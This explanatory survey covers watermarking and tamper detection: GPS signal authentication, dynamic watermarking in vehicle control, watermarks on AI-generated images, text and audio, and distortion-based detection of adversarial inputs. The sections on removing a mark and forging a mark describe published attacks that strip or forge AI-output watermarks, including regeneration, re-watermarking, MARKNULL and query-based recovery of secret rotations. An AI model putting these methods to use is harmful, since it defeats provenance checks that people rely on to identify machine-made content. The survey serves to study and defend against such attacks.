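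OSNMA protects the contents of the message, but the receiver calculates its position from the signal's timing. Chimera, a scheme for the American GPS, protects the signal itself with a watermark. A satellite replaces small pieces of its public ranging code with secret ones and later reveals the key that determined them. The receiver stores the raw signal and uses the key to check whether it contains the secret pieces. Because satellite signals are weaker than the background noise at the ground, an attacker would need a large antenna to read the pieces as they arrive. The US Air Force Research Laboratory included Chimera in the experiments for NTS-3, a test satellite launched in August 2025. Ordinary GPS satellites were not broadcasting Chimera at that point.

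Neither scheme prevents an attacker from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them moments later, because every code and watermark in the copy is valid. A delay does more harm to a navigation receiver than to a LiDAR, which times the outgoing and returning pulse with the same clock. A navigation receiver usually has a cheap clock and treats its error as one more unknown to solve for. If an attacker relays everything that one antenna receives, the receiver will calculate that antenna's position as its own and attribute the extra delay to its clock. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so even short delays to individual satellites' signals can cause large errors. A receiver with an accurate clock can notice a sudden jump in time, and other receivers look for distortion where the false copy overlaps the true signal.

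### Secret noise in a control command

Dynamic watermarking applies the same principle to a machine's movements by adding small secret changes to its commands. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) developed it in *Dynamic Watermarking* as a defence for networked control systems.

Suppose that a car is trying to stay in the centre of its lane. Let y[t] be its distance from the centre at step t, u[t] the steering command, and w[t] a random disturbance such as a bump. In the simplest model,

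y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·u[t] + w[t].

The constants a and b are known. The disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance σ_w². The controller calculates a command g[t] from the sensor readings, and the steering system adds secret noise e[t] with mean zero and variance σ_e², so that u[t] = g[t] + e[t].

The sensor reports a position z[t], which equals y[t] unless someone has tampered with it. Two quantities can be calculated from the reports:

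r[t+1] = z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·g[t] − b·e[t]

s[t+1] = z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·g[t]

With genuine reports, substituting the model into these expressions leaves r[t+1] = w[t] and s[t+1] = b·e[t] + w[t]. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, set out the resulting tests for this model:

- Test 1: over a long run, the average of r² should be σ_w².
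- Test 2: over a long run, the average of s² should be b²σ_e² + σ_w².

Suppose b = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ_e² = 0.5, and an attacker replays a recording from an earlier drive. The recorded positions reflect the old noise e′ and the old disturbances w′. The controller reacts to the recording as it did the first time, so s equals e′ + w′. Its variance is 1.5, which is the correct value, and the replay passes Test 2. But the controller computes r by subtracting the current noise e, which the recording does not contain, so r equals e′ + w′ − e. Its variance is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, whereas genuine readings give 1, and the replay fails Test 1.

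Test 2 is necessary because a different forgery can pass Test 1. If the attacker simulates the car's movement with random disturbances of variance 0.5 and no watermark, r has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as it should. But s has a variance of only 0.5 instead of 1.5, so the forgery fails Test 2.

A real controller can only average r² over a finite number of readings. If it uses windows of 100 readings and raises an alarm when the average exceeds 1.5, it will flag about 0.1% of genuine windows and miss about 3% of replayed ones. At 20 readings a second, each window takes five seconds.

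### What passing both tests proves

A short argument shows that a cleverer forgery than the two examples would also fail. Let d be what the attacker adds to r, so that r = w + d. Since s differs from r only by b·e, a report can pass both tests only if d is uncorrelated with e. An attacker who sees the car's true movement can work out the sum b·e + w, but not how much of it came from the watermark and how much from the bumps. When both are normally distributed, any d that the attacker calculates from that sum and earlier readings must be uncorrelated with w if it is uncorrelated with e. The average of r² is then σ_w² plus the average of d², so Test 1 holds only if the average of d² is zero.

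Real vehicles have several sensors and controls, and a command may take several steps to affect a reading. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the watermark takes two steps to reach the sensor, and a test that looks only one step back accepts completely false readings. The paper adjusts the test for this delay and proves that an attack that passes both of its tests has zero average power, meaning that the average square of the false signal tends to zero over time.

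The theorem requires a linear system that has known, unchanging parameters and that a feedback controller can stabilise. The noise must be independent and normally distributed, the watermark must vary every control, and its effect must eventually reach the sensors. The theorem also assumes that the false readings combine a fixed share of the true ones with a simulation of the system and random noise, which covers replays and some related attacks. The earlier proofs allowed arbitrary attacks but covered fewer kinds of system.

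### A simulated car and a small rover

A car's response to steering depends on its speed, so fixed parameters don't suit a drive with turns and lane changes. In *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) extended the tests to systems whose parameters change in a known way. In *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, Porter, Dey and colleagues (2020) tried an improved version on a car simulated in CarSim and on a real rover a tenth the size of a car.

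The simulated car followed a winding route of about 1.1 km at up to 7 metres per second, with random changes to its throttle and steering. In each of 200 runs, the researchers began replaying old measurements after 50 seconds. They blended the true readings into the false ones over 0.15 seconds so that a sudden jump wouldn't reveal the attack. The rover drove laps of a 39-metre track, and they attacked it the same way in 20 runs. The controllers combined the two tests into one score, calculated over the latest 21 steps for the car and 15 for the rover.

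In both experiments the score rose above the alarm threshold and stayed high as the attack continued. Porter and colleagues describe the detection as quick and repeatable, but do not report an average delay or a miss rate. They set the thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 0.002. If that rate applies to each check, a vehicle that checks 20 times a second would raise a false alarm every 25 seconds on average, although the alarms would cluster because the windows overlap.

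The test conditions were also easier than those on a public road. The simulated position readings had errors of about a tenth of a millimetre, and the rover's position came from a motion-capture system in the laboratory. The researchers calibrated the score with 200 simulated and 100 real runs over the same route, which wouldn't be possible for a car on an unfamiliar street. The experiments show that the method can work on a moving vehicle whose speed changes, but they are weak evidence that it would work on cars that rely on satellite positioning.

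### Finding out which car is which

Ko and colleagues use the same tests for a different purpose, to match the cars in a camera's picture to their network addresses. A roadside computer with a camera can detect that a car is about to hit an obstacle, and it can send radio messages to every car nearby, but it has no record of which address belongs to the car in danger. Satellite positions can be too inaccurate to tell apart cars that are close together, and drivers may not want to broadcast where they are.

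In this system, each car makes small random changes to its steering or speed and sends a record of them by radio together with its address. The computer runs the two tests on every car in view and assigns the address to the one whose movement fits the record. A failed test, which would normally raise an alarm over false readings, here means only that the record belongs to another car.

Ko and colleagues demonstrated the matching with a camera in a laboratory, and with two full-size cars and a traffic radar on a runway. They assume that all drivers and vehicles are honest. This is a strong assumption, since the cars transmit the signal that dynamic watermarking normally keeps secret. Someone who intercepted a record could send it again from another address, and the computer would match one car to two addresses.

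### Leaks, wind and short attacks

In the lane-keeping example, an attacker who knows e[t] can simulate the car's response to it, add disturbances of the right size, and pass both tests with entirely false positions. The attacker could learn e[t] through a leak, by predicting the output of a weak random-number generator, or by breaking into the computer that generates the noise. An intruder in that computer could also change the steering command directly. The method is therefore most useful when the sensor readings arrive over an untrusted network but the controller and steering are secure.

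A wrong model causes the opposite problem. If a steady crosswind pushes the car sideways by one unit at every step, then r = w + 1 and the average of r² is 2, as in the replay. Hespanhol and colleagues found in simulations of an autonomous vehicle that tests without a model of the wind couldn't distinguish it from an attack. When they added the wind to the model as a persistent disturbance, the tests could distinguish the two. But engineers have to anticipate each such disturbance, and a worn tyre or a heavy load also changes how a car responds.

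The watermark makes the car drive slightly worse. In the example, with a controller that steers in proportion to the car's distance from the centre, noise of variance σ_e² = 0.5 increases the variance of the car's position by 50%. Reducing σ_e² to 0.05 cuts this increase to 5%, but the replay then raises the variance of r only from 1 to 1.1. The controller would need more than 5,000 readings, which take over four minutes at 20 a second, to detect the replay as reliably as it previously did with 100.

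Short attacks are a serious gap in the guarantee. A false signal that lasts two seconds has zero average power over an infinitely long drive, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, although two seconds may be enough to cause a crash. Porter and colleagues accept that their guarantee covers only persistent attacks. They also note that dynamic watermarking can't detect zero-dynamics attacks, which manipulate parts of the system's state that the sensors can't observe, or cancel their own effects in the readings. These attacks require almost complete knowledge of the system.

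Steering noise protects a pedestrian detector indirectly. A replayed video of an empty road would sway with the noise from an earlier drive, and a controller that tracked the camera's movement could in principle detect the mismatch. But if an attacker pastes a single pedestrian into the live video, the rest of the picture still sways with the current noise. The controller would have to check the pasted figure's movement separately, and real pedestrians' own movement would complicate that check.

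## Watermarks that identify AI-generated media

A company that marks the pictures its AI models generate needs the mark to last for years while strangers crop, compress and repost the pictures, whereas the secret in a laser pulse has to last only until the echo returns. The company therefore uses a robust watermark. If the detector finds the mark, the picture probably came from the company's own model. The detector does not test whether a picture came from some other AI model.

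### Marking a finished picture

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image adds its watermark after the generator has finished. Google announced the system in August 2023 and has since used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues describe it in *SynthID-Image* (2025).

The system has two neural networks, an encoder f and a decoder g. The encoder takes a picture x and returns a nearly identical one, f(x), that contains the mark. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score for how likely it is to be marked. Engineers train the two together and apply a random distortion τ, such as rotation, compression or recolouring, to each picture before it reaches the decoder. They want g to give τ(f(x)) a high score and τ(x) a low score as often as possible, while the visible difference between x and f(x) stays below a limit ε.

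The mark can also carry a payload, a string of bits that might identify the model or customer behind the picture. The version Google offers partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. A longer payload or a more durable mark makes the changes to the picture easier to see. To check that the mark was invisible, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side. The goal was that they would pick out the marked one not much more often than by guessing. Outside raters saw only one version and looked for flaws. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs were the hardest to mark because they have few places to hide a signal. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked.

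In their tests, this version missed fewer watermarks and caused fewer visible flaws than the published alternatives. They set every detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. That rate is convenient for a comparison, but it would produce a million false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures.

A company can improve its decoder at any time, but it can't recall pictures already in circulation, so any weakness in an old encoder remains in every picture that encoder marked.

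### Marking the starting noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model that researchers often use for tests, the noise consists of 16,384 normally distributed numbers. A company can hide a mark in these numbers before generation begins. To read the mark, the detector estimates the noise from the picture by running the process backwards, which is called inversion. The noise can be recovered approximately even without the prompt.

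Tree-Ring (Wen et al., 2023) puts concentric rings into the frequency spectrum of the noise. The detector measures how closely the recovered spectrum matches the rings. Rings look the same when rotated, which helps the mark survive rotation. Every picture gets the same pattern by default (Duong, Lei and Lau, *PGID*, 2026), so someone with many marked pictures can learn to recognise the mark.

Gaussian Shading, from 2024, hides the message in the signs of the numbers that make up the generator's starting noise. The generator first encrypts the message so that its bits look random. In the simplest form, it then picks a positive number to encode a 1 and a negative number to encode a 0, and leaves the size random. The result is indistinguishable from ordinary noise, so the pictures should be as good as unmarked ones. With 16,384 numbers, the generator can repeat each bit of a 256-bit message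 64 times. Even if inversion gets 30% of the signs wrong, a majority vote among the 64 copies will give the wrong bit less than one time in a thousand.

The encryption needs a new random number for each picture, and the detector has to find out which one the generator used. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) points out that operators often reuse a few numbers to save time. Anyone who collects enough pictures can then tell the marked ones from the unmarked ones.

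Watermarks in a generator's starting noise don't alter the finished picture, but they tie the detector to that generator, so a company with ten models might need ten detectors. Gowal and colleagues chose to mark finished pictures mainly for this reason. They also expect detection to run far more often than marking, since social networks and search engines may check most of what people upload. That counts against watermarks in the noise, which are slow to detect because the detector has to invert the generation process.

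### Counting the matching bits

Suppose that a company's mark is a fixed string of 100 bits. The detector reads 100 bits from a picture, compares them with the string, and reports a mark if at least 75 match. If reading an unmarked picture is like tossing 100 fair coins, the false-alarm rate is

P(at least 75 matches) = [C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷,

where C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 100. An unmarked picture passes about 2.8 times in 10 million, or 280 times in a billion. With a threshold of 70 there would be about 39,000 false alarms in a billion pictures, and with 80 fewer than one.

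A higher threshold also makes the detector miss more marks. If each bit of a damaged mark has an 80% chance of being right, the picture has a 91% chance of reaching 75 matches. If each bit has only a 70% chance, the picture's chance falls to 16%.

Gowal and colleagues warn that the coin-toss calculation can mislead, because the bits a neural decoder reads are not independent fair coins. If the 100 bits formed 50 pairs, and both bits in a pair always matched or failed together, the average number of matches would still be 50, but the chance of at least 75 would rise to about 1.5 in 10,000. The company would then get about 150,000 false alarms in a billion pictures instead of the expected 280.

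The coin-toss figure is correct as an average over all the strings the company might have drawn at random, but the company draws only one string and uses it on billions of pictures. If the decoder reads nearly the same bits from every blank page, a company whose string resembles those bits will repeatedly flag blank pages.

Gowal and colleagues therefore measure the false-alarm rate directly. They collect n pictures known to be unmarked and count how many of them, m, score at least as high as the picture in question. The picture's p-value is

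p = (1 + m) / (n + 1).

A picture that outscores all n unmarked pictures gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1). A company therefore needs about a million unmarked pictures to support a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Those pictures also have to resemble the ones people will submit. A second test compares the score with those of marked pictures, and the detector can decline to answer when the two tests are inconclusive.

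### Text and audio

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 uses a secret key to select a new set of "green" tokens before each choice, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick them. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text will contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. Chance produces 130 or more only once or twice in 100,000 texts, so a count of 130 would strongly suggest a watermark. Short answers, and answers with only one correct wording, leave too few choices to carry a mark. In August 2026, Anthropic described its own method in *How Claude's text watermark works*. According to Lee and Chang, Anthropic has also announced a detection service that other software can query.

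Audio watermarks usually work like SynthID-Image, with one network adding a faint signal to the recording and another detecting it. AudioSeal, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere published in 2024, scores each moment separately, so it can locate a few machine-made words in an otherwise genuine speech. A company can mark the start of a recording while the model is still generating the rest, which reduces the delay. But telephone networks and messaging apps compress speech by discarding sounds that listeners hardly notice, and a watermark has to be hidden among those sounds. Wen and colleagues tested nine audio schemes in 2025 and found that none survived every kind of distortion.

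### Removing a mark

Removing the watermark from a generated picture harms people who then mistake it for a photograph. Forging a company's watermark on a picture that its model did not make may harm a photographer whose genuine evidence people dismiss as fake, or the company itself if the picture is illegal. Defending against one attack can make the other easier. If the company lowers its detection threshold from 75 matching bits to 70, an attacker has to destroy more bits to remove the watermark, but a forger needs to get fewer right.

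Regeneration can remove a mark by using a second generative model, one that adds no watermark, to rebuild the picture. The second model keeps what viewers notice and replaces the fine detail, along with any mark hidden there. The picture can therefore look the same after losing its mark, contrary to what designers who rely on fine detail assume. Marks in the starting noise tend to be more durable because the noise affects the whole composition. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID withstand weak forms of regeneration. They say that perfect security is impossible, and aimed to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale.

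In 2024 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a contest called Erasing the Invisible, in which teams tried to remove watermarks from images without degrading them. Teams knew which scheme had produced the watermarks in one track but not in the other. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. These results are little evidence about the schemes that companies use today, but later researchers have found attacks that require much less skill.

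Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, tried to remove a watermark by adding a second one. Embedders and removers both make small, invisible changes to alter a detector's answer, so a program built for one purpose might also work for the other. Designers often assume that watermarks can coexist, and an earlier study found that they often do when people combine them cooperatively. Bulychev and colleagues looked for combinations in which they do not.

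One study of re-watermarking, in which an attacker adds a second watermark to a marked picture, tested eight schemes as targets and six as sources of the second mark. It used two collections of pictures, for 96 combinations in total. Many second marks did little harm. But with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked pictures, a suitable second mark reduced detection almost to zero for three of the six schemes that mark finished pictures and for both schemes that add the mark during generation. For two other schemes, no second mark reduced detection below 50%. The strongest regeneration attacks in the comparison caused more than twice as much visible damage as re-watermarking finished pictures with the same scheme.

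An attacker would first need to know which mark a picture carries. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the scheme from the picture alone with an accuracy of 88% to 95%. Using this classifier, the attack reduced the share of bits read correctly by 25% to 48%, depending on the scheme. If nearly all of a mark's bits were correct before the attack, the smallest of these reductions would leave about 75% correct. In the 100-bit example, such a picture would still pass about half the time. A company might therefore still detect its mark, but it probably couldn't read the payload without very strong error correction.

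SynthID was not among the eight schemes. To overwrite a SynthID mark with another one, an attacker would need access to Google's encoder, whereas anyone can download the programs that Bulychev and colleagues used. Keeping the encoder private may therefore help against this attack, though a mark from a different scheme could still damage the original.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARKNULL*, tested SynthID-Image and report removing the mark every time. Their attack weakens the link between a picture and the noise from which a diffusion model would generate it. The attacker needs a public model but no access to Google's detector, so limiting queries to it would not help. Across nine other schemes, the attack reduced the share of watermark bits read correctly to 53% on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A faster version takes half a second per picture.

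The attack on SynthID was reportedly tested on only 20 pictures. Even if it succeeded on all 20, its true success rate could be as low as 86%. That would still be a serious failure of the watermark, but the attack needs to be tested on more pictures and on later versions of SynthID to establish how often it works in practice.

In April 2026 a developer released a program called reverse-SynthID and claimed to have reverse-engineered the watermark in pictures from Google's Gemini. Google denied the claim. Lee and Chang make a weaker claim, that the program approximates the SynthID detector. An approximation could still help an attacker by serving as a substitute model for finding adversarial examples. The most important question is whether Google's own detector still finds the watermark in pictures that the program has processed. An independent test on a large, varied set of watermarked pictures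 could settle this.

### Forging a mark

Watermarks in the starting noise can be forged without the key or the company's model. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., CVPR 2025) showed this using just one marked picture and an unrelated public model. Although the two models differed, the public one recovered noise similar enough to the original to reveal the mark's effect. A forger could then alter a real photograph until the company's detector accepted it as marked, or generate a new picture with the same mark from a different prompt. These watermarks had seemed hard to forge because the noise is secret and its owner controls the generator.

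Müller and colleagues could also use the method in reverse to remove marks. Duong and colleagues repeated the removal attack and tested a defence called PGID. Before reading the mark, PGID puts the suspect picture through many short cycles of adding noise and removing slightly more. This is meant to move the picture back towards its original state, since the attacker's change should act like extra noise.

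Without PGID, the strongest version of the attack reduced detection of Tree-Ring marks to about 11% and of Gaussian Shading marks to zero. The detector found all the marks with PGID. The attack had left only about 1% of the Gaussian Shading bits correct, far fewer than the half expected in an unmarked picture. A detector that also checked for suspiciously few correct bits could have found these marks without PGID, but an attacker who knew about the check could stop when half the bits were correct. The attack in these tests was designed before PGID existed, so it did not target that defence.

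PGID uses different settings against removal and forgery, so the company has to decide which to suspect. If the ordinary detector finds no mark, the company can use PGID to try to recover one. If the detector finds a mark on a picture that the company thinks it did not make, the company can check whether the mark disappears under PGID. This check could introduce a new error, in which a company wrongly disowns a harmful picture that its model generated. An outside body with no stake in the answer would be a better judge.

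To prevent forgery, Google's encoder also makes each mark depend on the picture, so copying a mark to another picture should fail. Gowal and colleagues also explored storing a short numerical description of each generated picture in a database. A forger would then need both a valid mark and a match in the database. This would be much harder, but the database and the number of accidental matches grow with every picture. A company might have to delete old entries, and could then no longer use them to refute a forgery.

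A watermark can mislead without being forged. Google marks photographs that users edit with Gemini, as well as pictures that Gemini generates from scratch. If someone asks Gemini to brighten a real photograph of a crime, the result will carry a genuine mark. The mark correctly shows that Google's AI processed the picture, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the crime never happened.

### Whether any mark can resist removal

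Removal attacks on particular schemes leave open whether a better scheme could stop them all. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that none can. They define a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without a significant loss of quality. Their argument has four premises:

1. The attacker can tell whether a changed output is still at least as good a response to the prompt as the original.
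2. The attacker can make random changes to an output, each with some minimum chance of preserving its quality.
3. A series of such changes can lead from any good output to any other, and after enough steps the result no longer depends on the starting point.
4. The detector rarely flags an output that someone produced independently of the secret key.

The attacker makes random changes one at a time and keeps only those that preserve quality. By the third premise, this eventually produces a good output unrelated to the original or its key. By the fourth, the detector will probably not flag that output. If the false-alarm rate is ε, the attack succeeds with probability close to 1 − ε. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half that probability, because it assumes the third premise only above a certain level of quality. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which scheme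 the company used.

A defender can't easily reject the fourth premise, because a detector with many false alarms would be useless. The first premise has become more plausible since 2023, as AI models have become better at judging text and pictures. Zhang and colleagues defend the second premise by pointing out that watermarking also requires having many good outputs to choose from. If a mathematical question has only one correct answer in one format, the company can't watermark the answer and an attacker can't vary it.

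The third premise is the most doubtful. Zhang and colleagues assume it without proving it for real essays or pictures. There might be good outputs that small changes can't reach without passing through bad ones. The theorem also limits the attacker's work only in terms of the number of steps, which could be large enough to make the attack impractical.

Their experiments show that a much shorter series of changes can be enough. They attacked three text watermarks on passages of about 200 tokens from Llama 2, a language model that is now several generations old. For the green-token scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations above that of unmarked text, which is too low for a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less to flag. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original passages to the altered ones, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.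 The attack also worked on two image watermarks, though the researchers called those results preliminary. These results don't prove the third premise, because the attacker only has to damage the mark, not reach every good output.

The theorem guarantees that the output keeps its quality as the watermark is removed, but its content may change completely. That does not matter to a student who wants any good essay, but a thief who wants to sell a particular illustration may have to stop altering it before the watermark is gone.

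### A proof of security under tighter limits

In October 2026 Lee and Chang published a proof that an attacker who can make only a limited change to an image with their watermark can do little better than add random noise. Their watermark, like Gaussian Shading, uses the signs of the starting noise. In older schemes of this kind, an attacker who recovers the noise can see which signs are easiest to reverse, so a small targeted change does more damage than a random one of the same size.

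An earlier defence hid the signs by applying a secret rotation to the noise. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, this rotation is in 16,384 dimensions, and the company used the same one for every picture. Lee and Chang showed that someone who can query the detector can work out the rotation. They used about 268 million simulated queries, which took 23 hours on five graphics processors. The directions they recovered had an average similarity to the true ones of between 0.87 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give less than 0.01. A real attacker would need to get that many answers from a company's detector, but only once.

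The new scheme keeps one permanent secret rotation and applies an additional, fresh rotation to half of the noise in each picture. The detector's answers about one picture then reveal almost nothing useful about the next. The other half of the noise contains the information needed to undo the fresh rotation, so the detector reads that half first and then checks the rest. The same attack on this scheme achieved a similarity of at most 0.01.

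The proof compares an attacker who may change the noise by at most ε with one who adds purely random noise of size √2·ε. The first attacker's chance of success exceeds the second's by at most a negligible amount. The factor √2 arises because the first attacker may learn which directions belong to each half of the noise, though not how the signs are arranged within them. This attacker can put the whole change into one half, which doubles the change's power per dimension there. Random noise must be √2 times as large to have the same effect on that half.

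Random noise can also remove a watermark if there is enough of it. In a test on 100 pictures, the highest noise level removed 8% of simple marks and 17% of marks with a 512-bit message. A targeted attack of the same size removed 8% and 19%, so it had no clear advantage.

The proof assumes that the cryptographic components are secure and that the attacker sends all queries to the detector in one batch, before seeing any answers. Lee and Chang outline how an attacker who chose each query based on earlier answers could probably recover both rotations, and they leave a defence against this to future work. They suggest that companies slow such attackers down by limiting queries, which the attacker has to send one after another.

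The limit ε also applies to the starting noise, not the visible picture, so an edit that people barely notice could change the recovered noise a great deal. The proof doesn't cover attacks that exploit the inversion process, and Lee and Chang rely on experiments for these. Their mark survived a standard regeneration attack at all three strengths they tried, but this is much weaker evidence than a proof.

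The results of the two papers do not conflict, because they concern different attackers:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and Chang |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Unlimited | At most ε in the starting noise |
| What the attacker must preserve | Quality as a response to the prompt | Closeness to the original noise |
| Access to the detector | None needed | One batch of queries |
| Conclusion | Removal succeeds | Removal does little better than random noise |

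Zhang and colleagues exclude schemes that only have to resist limited changes from their impossibility argument, and say that these might withstand removal. If an attacker used their method on Lee and Chang's watermark, the changes would eventually add up to more than ε, and the proof would no longer apply. A company can therefore hope to protect a particular picture against small changes, but if the impossibility argument's premises hold, it can't stop a patient attacker who will accept any picture that fits the same prompt.

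### What a missing mark means

A detector may find no mark in a machine-made picture because someone removed the mark or ordinary editing damaged it. The company may also have left the picture unmarked because it was nearly uniform. The picture may carry another company's mark, which this detector can't read, or it may come from a generator that adds no mark, such as an open model whose user has switched the function off.

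Suppose that half the pictures a newsroom receives are machine-made, that 60% of these carry a mark its detector can read, and that the detector finds 95% of those marks. It will then find marks in 57% of the machine-made pictures and miss the other 43%. If false alarms are negligible, the share of machine-made pictures among those without a detected mark is

(0.5 × 0.43) / (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5) ≈ 30%.

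The missing mark lowers the probability that the picture is machine-made from 50% to 30%, which is not enough to show that it is genuine. The drop is smaller when someone intends to deceive the newsroom, because that person will probably choose a generator that adds no mark or remove the mark. If only 5% of deceptive pictures have a readable mark, its absence lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49%.

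To show that a picture is genuine, a newsroom needs positive evidence, such as a signature made in the camera or a witness who was there. It can also use a detector that looks for traces of generation, though detectors make errors too.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

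Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies are exempt, as are some uses in law enforcement. Separately, organisations and professionals that use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

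The article does not prescribe a watermark. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way. Under drafts of the code, providers were to combine an invisible watermark with digitally signed metadata where the medium allows, because neither is sufficient alone. They were also to offer a free way to check whether their systems had produced an item.

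This last request creates a security problem. A public detector lets journalists and voters check pictures, but it also lets attackers send the queries that Lee and Chang's attack requires. A provider can limit the number of queries per account, but an attacker who needs only one large batch can split it among many accounts. The qualification about technical feasibility also means that regulators will have to decide how robust a mark must be when researchers have removed most of the published ones. A provider that uses a weak scheme could claim that nothing better was feasible.

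## How distortion detection works

When an input has no watermark or signature to check, a defender can still look for distortion.

Engineers use "distortion" to mean three things: a departure from the statistics of clean data, an unstable output from the detector, and a deformed physical signal. All three also have harmless causes, which are much more common than attacks.

Distortion detection tests whether an input has the regularities of clean data, which tampering can disturb. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and an attacker who slightly alters thousands of them makes them less similar. Untampered photographs can also fail the test, because camera noise in dim light makes neighbouring pixels less similar, JPEG compression leaves faint edges between blocks of pixels, and fog reduces contrast. An engineer can add noisy, compressed and foggy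 pictures to the clean data so that the test accepts them, but it will then also accept some attacks that resemble them. An untampered picture of something new, such as a type of vehicle missing from the clean data, may look as unusual as an attack.

A test for instability alters the input slightly, for instance by smoothing it, and checks whether the detector's answer changes. A computed attack often depends on exact pixel values, which smoothing destroys, whereas a clear picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian afterwards. Ordinary noise and light compression rarely change a confident answer, so they should cause few false alarms. Rain is more likely to cause them, because it can leave a real pedestrian's score so close to the threshold that a little smoothing pushes it below. An unfamiliar object may cause no alarm if the detector gives the same wrong answer both times.

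Some signals have a shape that engineers know in advance. A satellite-navigation signal, for example, produces a symmetrical peak inside the receiver, and a false signal that overlaps the true one makes the peak lopsided. Checking for this distortion doesn't require a large collection of typical examples, but it does require a good model of distortions with innocent causes, such as reflections from buildings.

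### Rebuilding the picture

MagNet, which Meng and Chen (2017) presented in *MagNet*, is a well-known test for departures from clean data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a shorter description and then rebuilds the picture from it. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder only on clean pictures, so it learned to rebuild those well. An attacked picture contains details that the network has not learned to reproduce, so the rebuilt version should differ more from the original. The size of the difference is the reconstruction error,

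E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ = (Σ |xᵢ − ae(x)ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where x is the picture, ae(x) the rebuilt version and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i.

The value of p determines which differences count most. Suppose a picture has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. If the rebuilt version is wrong by 0.01 at every pixel, the error is 7.84 for p = 1 and 0.28 for p = 2. If it is wrong by 0.8 at a single pixel, the error is 0.8 in both cases. The widespread difference therefore gives the larger error when p = 1 but the smaller one when p = 2. Meng and Chen used both values of p on pictures of handwritten digits.

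Each threshold was set so that the test flagged at most 0.1% of 5,000 clean digits. The threshold therefore depended on the five or so most unusual digits, and a different sample might have given a noticeably different value.

MagNet is trained without attacked pictures, so it isn't tied to one known method of attack. But it still depends on attacks moving pictures a measurable distance from the clean data. It also can't distinguish an attack from an untampered picture of a kind missing from its training data. A detector trained only on digits should reject a photograph of a tiger, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

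Very small changes may leave the reconstruction error below the threshold. MagNet therefore gives the classifier the rebuilt picture instead of the original, which may remove the attack. But *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against attacks that keep the sum of all the pixel changes small, even when the attacker doesn't know that MagNet is in use.

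### Traces between neighbouring pixels

Steganography is the practice of hiding messages in pictures or other data, and steganalysis is the search for them. Hiding a message and making an adversarial example both require small changes to many pixels, so a test for one might find the other. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) argued for borrowing such methods because researchers in steganalysis and media forensics have always faced opponents who try to evade detection.

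*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested distortion detection on ordinary photographs. Its simpler method starts with the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Suppose five pixels in a patch of sky have the values 120, 121, 121, 122 and 123 on a scale from 0 to 255. The differences are 1, 0, 1 and 1. If an attacker changes each pixel by one level, the values might become 121, 120, 122, 121 and 124. Nobody would see this on a screen, but the differences are now −1, 2, −1 and 3, and the brightness zigzags where it used to rise smoothly.

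The software counts how often each difference between neighbouring pixels follows each pair of earlier differences, in eight directions across the picture. It considers differences from −3 to 3, which gives 7³ = 343 possible sequences of three. It averages the horizontal and vertical results into one set and the diagonal results into another, giving 686 numbers that describe the picture. A more elaborate method uses 34,671 numbers. A group of simple linear classifiers then learns which values indicate an attack.

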